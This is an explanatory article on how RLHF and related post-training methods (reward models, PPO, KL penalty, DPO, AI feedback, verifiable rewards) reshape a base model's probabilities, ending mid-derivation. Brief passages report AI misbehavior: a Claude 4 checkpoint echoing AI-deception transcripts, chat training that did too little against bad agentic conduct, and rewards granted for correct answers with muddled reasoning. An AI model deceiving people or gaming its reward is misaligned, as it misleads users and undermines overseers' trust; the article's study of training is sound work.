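# How reinforcement learning from human feedback changes chat models trained on next-token prediction

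## What does a language model do before it gets human feedback?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat models, which are large language models that developers have trained to answer users as an assistant. A language model is a program that takes in some text and gives a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text throughout a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. The second stage, post-training, is all the training after that. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that score well on a measure learned from human preferences.

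People often call ChatGPT "just autocomplete", after the phone feature that suggests the next word of a message. To judge how accurate that description is, we need to know what the model does before it is trained on human feedback and what that training changes.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers choose the model's vocabulary of tokens by running an algorithm over a sample of text to find the most common strings of characters. They don't use only whole words because new names and technical terms keep appearing, and no list could hold them all. In *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide for researchers, Barolo (2026) puts the usual size of a vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most are complete words, and roughly a third are fragments that the model can combine into rarer words. In a once-famous failure, language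 models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few numbered tokens rather than as individual letters.

The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. These probabilities add up to 100%, and together they are called the next-token distribution. In Barolo's example, the text so far is "The study found that", and the model gives 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. These figures estimate how text of this kind tends to continue, not what any actual study found.

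The probability of a sequence of tokens is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token in turn. If the model gives "participants" a probability of 8%, and then gives "reported" 10% after "participants", the two words together have a probability of 0.08 × 0.10, or 0.8%. So although the model predicts one token at a time, it also assigns a probability to every possible complete answer.

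### How pretraining sets the probabilities

The distribution depends on the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. During pretraining the model processes a passage and computes a next-token distribution at each position, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that really came next. The measure of error, called the loss, is

loss = −log p,

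where p is that probability and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the passage in the training data runs "The study found that participants". The model gave "participants" 8%, so the loss is −log 0.08, or about 2.53. Had the passage continued with "students", at 3%, the loss would have been 3.51. The program then nudges all the parameters in the direction that makes the loss smaller. If later training raises the 8% to 16%, the loss at this position drops to 1.83, and at 100% it would be zero.

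Next-token prediction scales so far because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label it. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that developers often train models on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that they gather 10 to 20 times as much text as they use.

The average of this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies in the training text. For example, if "yes" follows a phrase 70% of the time and "no" follows it 30% of the time, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61 on that phrase. The average rises to 0.69 if the model gives each word 50%, and to 0.76 if it gives "yes" 90%, because the loss is then much higher when "no" follows. Pretraining thus favors a model that spreads its probability as widely as the text varies, and doesn't reward it for settling on the best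 continuation.

The figure of 0.61 is the entropy of the 70–30 split. Entropy is the average of −log p over a distribution's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it measures how spread out the distribution is. Two outcomes at 50% each have an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split has 0.33, and a certain outcome has 0. Because real text is never fully predictable, some loss remains however good the model gets.

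### From probabilities to text

To generate text, the computer picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. It usually picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which is called sampling. Each pick affects the distributions that follow, so the same prompt can produce quite different continuations if, for example, the computer draws "women" instead of "participants" early on.

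Always taking the most likely token avoids randomness, but Barolo notes that it makes for dull and repetitive text. Drawing from the raw distribution can derail a passage, because each odd token is very unlikely but there are so many of them that one turns up fairly often. Most systems therefore adjust the distribution first, with a setting called temperature. The computer raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Two tokens at 80% and 20% become 94% and 6% at a temperature of 0.5, and 67% and 33% at a temperature of 2. The entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.22 at the lower temperature and rises to 0.64 at the higher one. Two other settings discard the least likely tokens. Top-k keeps only a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens up to a fixed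 total probability.

All of these settings apply after the model has computed its distribution, and anyone running the model can change them between prompts. Post-training changes the model's parameters, and therefore the distribution itself.

### What a base model does with a question

Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a base model that Meta released in 2024. Given the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base model continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", and then moves on to John McCain, senator for Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that other developers built on the same base, responds to the same prompt with a full sentence naming Bush as president, followed by the dates of his two terms. Both models name the right president, but the base model continues the prompt as if it were the start of a document,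 here apparently a list of who held which office, and nothing in pretraining marks the president's name as the place to stop.

A base model may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions. In January 2022, OpenAI replaced GPT-3, its base model from 2020, as the default for its customers with InstructGPT, a version trained further on human feedback. OpenAI illustrated the difference with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3's output, which The Decoder reproduced, was four more requests of the same sort, about gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 predicts the pattern "if this was text on a random webpage". A web page that contains one such request may well be a list of exercises, in which case the most likely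 next line is another exercise.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, gives several more examples. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments in French. When asked what a certain list does in a piece of code, it produced four quiz-style options labeled A to D without answering the question. The researchers did not pick among the outputs, but they chose the prompts to make a point, so these examples are weak evidence of how common such behavior was. They do report that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. Sampling would be expected to produce such a mix, because some pages with a question like this are quizzes and others are explanations, and the model divides its probability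 between them.

When a base model does answer a question, the answer may not be serious. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, and it answered at once that the pumpkin was a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. They caution that GPT-3 could handle questions better than any of these examples suggest, because nobody had first prompted it into a question-answering mode.

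### Drawing out an answer

A user can get a base model to answer a question by writing a prompt that contains a few other questions with their answers, followed by the new question. The likely continuation is then an answer. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this on dozens of tasks without changing the model's parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with several, usually between 10 and 100. The last score matched or beat those of the best models trained specifically for the task and also tested without reference texts. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, GPT-3's score rose from 81.5 with no examples to 85.0 with several.

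These gains are modest compared with the starting scores, which suggests that on such tasks the model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and the examples mainly show it what kind of text to produce. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one it saw in training, and the answer may well differ from task to task.

Researchers still use base models by giving them text to continue. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), which studied how well models imitate particular people, gave base models the transcript of a Reddit thread or a chat, without instructions, and cut it off right after the next speaker's name. The model then wrote that speaker's message, since that is what follows a name in a transcript. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how chat models come by their usual character,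 needed base models to describe themselves. Because base models are not trained to take turns, the researchers wrote the opening words of a self-description and let the models finish it. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), used the word "coaxed" for this kind of work.

### Why "autocomplete" fits a base model fairly well

Comparing a base model to autocomplete is reasonable. It was trained to predict the next token, and it responds to a prompt by continuing the text, such as by extending a list or filling in the next line of a transcript, whether or not that helps the person typing. Ouyang and colleagues likewise note that this training objective differs from following the user's instructions helpfully and safely. People who build these systems also make the comparison. Lambert calls the product of pretraining "a glorified autocomplete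 model", and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, compares it to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine" in a summary of its *persona selection model*.

A base model is far more capable than the autocomplete on a phone keyboard, which could not get 64% of a set of trivia questions right. To give high probability to the correct name after "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a model must have stored the fact in some form. It must also have stored knowledge of grammar, arithmetic and how different kinds of people write. In *The Persona Selection Model*, the longer post behind Anthropic's summary, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that models learn during pretraining to simulate many different characters. So "autocomplete" describes the base model's task and habits well, but gives a poor idea of how much the model must contain to do that task. Whether the word still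 suits a chat model is a separate dispute.

### Chatbot text in recent base models

Most of the textbook examples come from GPT-3, whose training data predates ChatGPT. Newer base models are less clear examples of models trained on human writing, because the web now contains a great deal of chatbot output. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add machine-written text. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them. A LessWrong post, *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant*, points to a related case in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4, in which an early checkpoint sometimes wrote text resembling transcripts that an earlier paper on AI deception had put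 online.

Other developers add such material on purpose. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data in full. Before releasing the base model, the institute gave it another round of next-token training, known as midtraining, on 100 billion selected tokens. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), about 6% of these were instructions paired with responses, and a little over 8% were "thinking traces", step-by-step reasoning that mostly came from other AI models. The developers wanted to prepare the model for post-training, but the data also improved the base model. In a test on an earlier version of the mix, adding the two kinds of data while keeping the total amount of text the same raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

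The same developers tried leaving in the special tokens that chat software uses to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The base model then produced those tokens itself, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the grading program could no longer find the answers. The developers removed the tokens and separated the messages with blank lines instead. A base model of this kind has already been trained on responses to instructions before post-training begins, though only by predicting the next token.

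A recent base model may answer a question politely and in full partly because its training data included chatbots doing so. If so, comparing it with the chat model made from it will understate what post-training would do to a model that had not seen such text. Comparisons that use GPT-3 avoid this problem, but GPT-3 dates from 2020. A newer exception is talkie, a base model with 13 billion parameters that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Willison, *Introducing talkie*, 2026).

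## How is human feedback turned into training?

The InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a base model, into an assistant in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked answers that models had written, and a separate model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the assistant wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

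OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. It chose them with a screening test that measured how well they spotted sensitive content, how often their rankings matched the researchers' and how well they answered delicate prompts. OpenAI told them, while they labeled training data, to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness.

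The contractors wrote the earliest prompts themselves, because customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. Later prompts came mostly from customers who were trying out early versions of InstructGPT. Nearly half of the customer prompts (45.6%) asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for ideas. About 96% of the data was in English. The training prompts divide up as follows:

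| Step | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Total | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

### Learning from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning is still next-token prediction, with the same loss as pretraining but different text. In the new text, a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old is followed by an explanation that a person wrote for training, so the model becomes more likely to begin an explanation and less likely to produce another request. The example answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for the customers' prompts.

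Imitation has limits as a way to improve answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that the next-token loss does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms. It also pushes the model to give probability to every example in the data, including the poor ones. Another reason to collect comparisons is that people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an excellent one.

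Ouyang and colleagues found that a model that was better at predicting contractors' example answers did not always get higher ratings from them. In training, the researchers made 16 passes through the example answers. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting example answers held back from training, but its ratings kept improving with further passes.

### Turning rankings into a score

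A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,207 prompts gave several hundred thousand comparisons. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. For each pair, its loss is

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ is its score for the answer that the contractor preferred, r₂ is its score for the other answer, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) is a function that turns any difference d into a probability between 0 and 1.

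Suppose the reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the predicted chance that a contractor prefers the first answer is 73%. If the contractor chose the first answer, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the contractor chose the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the contractor chose.

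This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to work out scores from pairwise choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. As in chess, only the gap matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would also imply 73%. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI set it so that the contractors' example answers averaged 0.

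OpenAI built the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model by replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. The company used this reward model to train assistants of every size, up to 175 billion parameters, because training a reward model of that largest size could be unstable.

The quality of the score depends on how consistent people are. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on others'. The models predicted the new contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had learned from. The models therefore matched a contractor's choices about as often as another contractor did, but reinforcement learning uses the models' scores as if they were the true measure of quality.

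### Reinforcement learning on whole answers

In the last step, the training program picks a prompt, the assistant writes a complete answer by sampling tokens, and the reward model gives the whole answer one score. OpenAI did this 256,000 times, or about eight times for each prompt.

The program compares each answer's score with a predicted score. Another model, the value function, makes the prediction from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. The score minus the prediction is the advantage. If the value function predicted 0.5 and the answer scored 1.5, the advantage is +1, and the program makes the tokens in the answer more likely. If the answer scored −0.5, the advantage is −1, and the program makes them less likely.

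Methods that work this way are policy gradient methods, "policy" being the usual word in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model and each token is an action. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the update as the average of

advantage × gradient of log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token it chose, and the gradient is the direction of change in the parameters that raises log p fastest. Pretraining follows the gradient of log p too, always upward, for the token that came next in a human text. In reinforcement learning the token is one that the model drew itself, and the advantage decides whether its probability goes up or down and by how much.

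It is hard to tell from one score which tokens raised or lowered it. If a good answer contains a clumsy phrase, training may make that phrase more likely along with the rest of the answer. The value function helps because it predicts the score again after each token, so a sudden drop suggests where the answer went wrong. Averaging over many answers also helps, since a phrase that appears equally often in good and bad answers is made more likely by the good ones and less likely by the bad ones.

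The training signal is therefore much sparser than in pretraining, where a 1,000-token passage contains a correct next token at every position. An InstructGPT answer, which could be up to 1,000 tokens long, received only a judgment of its overall quality, with no target text for comparison. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it listed the lack of a "source of truth" during reinforcement learning as one reason the model sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers.

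A score for the whole answer can reflect properties that no single token has, such as whether the answer contradicts itself or leaves out something important. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own writing. In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts the next token of text that a person wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues name this mismatch as another weakness of training on human examples alone.

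### Limiting how far the model moves

OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues had developed on simulated robots and Atari games. The program makes several updates from each batch of answers, but after the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that produced them. PPO limits these updates, which can otherwise become large enough to ruin the model.

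PPO divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clips how much changing this ratio can improve the training objective. InstructGPT set the limit at 0.2, or 20% in either direction. Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 10% when it wrote an answer with a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further on the same batch brings no more improvement. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 8%. The clipping does not apply to a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction, so training can still correct the mistake.

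Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with a 20% limit averaged 0.82. The version with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than the random policy.

Clipping limits the change from one batch, but InstructGPT's training had 500 batches of 512 answers each, and many small steps could still take the model a long way. A second limit, the KL penalty, depends on the total distance from a fixed reference model, which for InstructGPT was the model after supervised fine-tuning. The reward that the algorithm maximizes is

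reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which equals the average of the logarithm over the model's own answers.

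OpenAI set β to 0.02. If each token in a 100-token answer becomes 10% more likely than under the reference model, for example going from 20% to 22%, the whole answer becomes about 13,800 times more likely, because the token probabilities multiply. The natural logarithm of 13,800 is 9.5, so the deduction is 0.02 × 9.5, or 0.19. The change is worth making only if the reward model scores this answer more than 0.19 higher than the one the model would otherwise have written.

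Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

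OpenAI also mixed ordinary pretraining text into this step. Reinforcement learning alone had lowered the model's scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The mixing reversed most of the drop, while a stronger KL penalty did not. For every answer the model wrote, OpenAI also trained it on eight pretraining examples with the usual next-token loss. The paper normally uses the name InstructGPT for models trained this way, so these models kept learning to predict ordinary text during reinforcement learning.

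All this took little computing power compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model's reinforcement learning run, 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining (a petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at a million billion calculations per second). The two feedback steps together used less than 2% as much computing power as pretraining.

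### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

OpenAI said in November 2022 that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT and slightly different data. The company started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, the successors to GPT-3. For the supervised step, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they could consult suggestions written by a model. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogues.

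To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI had trainers chat with the assistant. It then picked one of the assistant's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the reward model's scores with PPO and repeated the process several times. The announcement does not give the number of trainers, conversations or rankings, so the InstructGPT figures are only a rough guide to the scale. OpenAI noted that the trainers' preference for long, thorough-looking answers had made ChatGPT wordy.

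### Origins in games and summaries

The method was first developed for tasks that don't involve language. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks in which people can recognize good behavior but can't easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it, such as controlling a robot whose body is very unlike a human's. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. A reward model learned from these choices while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the system on the rewards the model predicted. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

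Ziegler and colleagues applied this approach to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They asked people to choose the best of four texts, because people had trouble giving consistent numerical grades. With 5,000 choices, GPT-2 learned to continue a story in a cheerful or vivid style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. The approach worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, possibly because raters had treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

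Stiennon and colleagues responded by training and monitoring their raters more closely. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The researchers used 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. InstructGPT used much the same method, but on the full range of customer requests rather than a single task.

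### Direct preference optimization

PPO is awkward to run because the developer has to manage four models (the assistant, the reference model, the reward model and the value function) and keep producing new answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains on comparisons without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model.

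It rests on a mathematical fact about the reward with a KL penalty. For any reward model, there is one ideal set of answer probabilities that maximizes this reward on average, and the equation for it can be turned around to express the score in terms of the probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x).

The last term, c(x), is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The reward model's loss uses the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the remaining expression straight into that loss:

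loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]),

where y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. The assistant's own probabilities now take the place of the score, and the program can train the assistant on a fixed set of comparisons, much as it would train a reward model.

At the start of training, the assistant and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and both answers have 100 tokens. If training makes each token of the preferred answer 5% more likely and each token of the rejected answer 5% less likely, the difference inside the brackets grows to 1. The implied chance that a person prefers the first answer is then 73%, as in the earlier example, and the loss falls to 0.31.

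The updates are strongest for pairs that the assistant ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. In their tests on controlling sentiment, summarizing posts and answering single questions, DPO did as well as PPO or better. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

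DPO learns from human preferences, but it is not reinforcement learning, because the assistant doesn't write new answers and receive scores for them during training. DPO can learn only from the answers already in its data, while PPO keeps scoring what the assistant currently writes. People often use "RLHF" loosely for both methods.

### Feedback from AI raters

The comparisons don't have to come from people. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. The researchers wrote a list of about ten principles, which they called a constitution, and used it in two stages.

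In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The researchers then had it criticize its own reply in light of a principle and rewrite it. When asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, the assistant first recommended an app, then wrote a critique calling this an invasion of privacy, and advised against it in the rewrite. Anthropic used the rewritten replies for supervised fine-tuning.

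In the second stage, the new model wrote pairs of replies, and an AI model chose the better one according to a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and then ran reinforcement learning as before. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. A follow-up from Anthropic, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), describes a reward model trained on 97,706 AI-made comparisons and no human feedback. The researchers also trained a version with an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness, so that the assistant would not become less helpful.

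Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI feedback directly. Their AI rater was a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not been through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave it a text and two responses, and used its next-token probabilities for "1" and "2" as its preference. Because the rater tended to favor a response based on its position, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

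Human judges preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from a supervised model 71% of the time. A model trained on human feedback beat the same supervised model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. The judges rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's replies harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback model's. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

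They also tried leaving out the reward model and having the AI rater grade each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, which worked at least as well. On these tasks, then, AI raters could take over most of the labeling, though people still chose the rater's instructions and judged the results.

### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematics competition problem in which the task is to count the pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The reward is 1 if the model's final answer is 117, which is correct, and 0 otherwise. Developers use software tests in the same way to check code.

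The rest of the procedure resembles RLHF. The model writes an answer and receives one score for it, and the algorithm changes the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. But the score measures whether the answer passed the check, while in RLHF it predicts whether a person would like the answer. A correct answer with muddled reasoning gets the full score unless the developer adds another reward.

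A check of this kind is useless if the model never passes it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a model being trained to search for information. It wrote every search query in an invalid format, so every attempt failed and the reward stayed flat. After supervised fine-tuning taught it the format, some attempts succeeded, and reinforcement learning could make those more likely. Developers can also give partial credit for correct intermediate steps, which helps when complete success is rare.

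### Human preferences in current practice

By 2026, how much post-training depended on human preferences varied widely with the model's purpose. The reinforcement learning stage may not use them at all. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model, Mellum 2, whose developers followed supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards only. Every prompt in their data had a clear automatic check, and they did not want errors in a reward model to mislead the training. They used this approach for both the version that answers instructions and the one that reasons at length first.

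*What Broke & Why*, from November 2026, reports that developers of models for reasoning and agent work (carrying out tasks with tools) "often" skip preference tuning "entirely". Other developers keep it as a middle stage. Olmo 3, for example, went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and Clay and colleagues used the checkpoints from both stages as starting points for reinforcement learning.

Human feedback has mattered more for general assistants, at least until recently. In a research post that MarketNews reproduced, Anthropic says that the "vast majority" of its alignment training for Claude 4, released in 2025, used standard RLHF data from chats. Alignment training here means training meant to shape the model's conduct, not all of post-training. Anthropic now thinks this data did too little to discourage bad behavior when the model acts as an agent, because it contained no examples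 of tool use.

It is less clear how much human preferences contribute to training the newest Claude models. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, underwent "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant that follows the values in Claude's constitution. This describes the aim of the training but not the balance between human raters, AI raters and automatic checks. The company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, has a section on crowd workers next to the one on training data, which suggests that hired people still play some part in training.

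## How does the feedback stage change the model's probabilities?

Together, the reward model and the KL penalty determine the ideal probabilities for the model's answers. The formula for them multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a number that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Real training only approaches these ideal probabilities, and some recent developers have dropped the KL penalty, which the formula depends on. For RLHF as OpenAI first used it on chat models, though, the formula shows which answers gain probability, which lose it and by how much.

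### What training maximizes

For a given prompt x, the training program tries to maximize the penalized reward introduced earlier, averaged over the answers y that the model π writes:

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is again the reference model. Written out in full, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = sum over all answers y of π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Suppose the reference model answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and training changes these probabilities to 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3), or 0.12. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

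The order of the two models matters. Swapping them in this example gives 0.15 instead of 0.12, and the difference can be much larger. If the trained model stopped saying "no" altogether, KL(π‖π₀) would be only 0.36, while KL(π₀‖π) would be infinite. The penalty in RLHF is therefore fairly small for a model that stops giving some of its old answers, but large for one that often writes what the reference model would almost never write. Supervised fine-tuning uses the opposite order. As Lambert points out in *Lecture 10*, it minimizes the divergence with the training data in first place, so the loss becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer in the data.

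### Deriving the best probabilities

To find the maximum, give each answer a weight equal to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and call the sum of all the weights Z(x). Dividing each weight by this sum turns the weights into probabilities:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

A short proof in Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that no other probabilities do better. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

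r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

This is the equation behind DPO, with β log Z(x) as the term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting it for the reward in the objective makes the reference model cancel out, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*).

Training cannot change the first term. The second term is zero when the model's probabilities equal π\*, and otherwise it lowers the objective. So π\* is the only maximum, and raising the objective means bringing the model closer to π\*.

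Only the differences between rewards matter, as in the reward model's own predictions. The size of those differences matters only relative to β, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

Nobody can compute π\* directly for a real chat model, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Reinforcement learning instead approaches π\* by sampling answers.

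### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the best answer is also the rarest. With β = 1, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(2) = 7.39. The weights are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which add up to 1.75, and dividing by 1.75 gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Lower values of β shift more of the probability to the third answer:

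| | Answer 1 (reward 0) | Answer 2 (reward 1) | Answer 3 (reward 2) | Average reward | KL divergence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.75 |
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.99 | 0.00 |

Lowering the sampling temperature would make the most likely answer even more likely but keep the answers in the same order, whereas the feedback stage can reverse that order. A temperature of 0.5, for example, would raise the first answer from 70% to 88% and cut the third to less than 1%.

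The entropy in the table first rises and then falls almost to zero as feedback gets stronger. When the reference model puts most of its probability on a poor answer, weak feedback spreads the probability more evenly, and only strong feedback concentrates it. Under the formula, feedback can therefore make answers more varied, although researchers have measured a loss of variety in many chat models.

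### From answers to tokens

A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, so the change to whole answers has to show up as changes to tokens. Suppose the model has written part of an answer, s, and t is a possible next token. Under π\*, the probability of t is the total weight of all the answers that begin with s and t, divided by the total weight of all the answers that begin with s. Writing out both totals gives

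π\*(t|s) = π₀(t|s) × E[exp(r/β) | s, t] / E[exp(r/β) | s],

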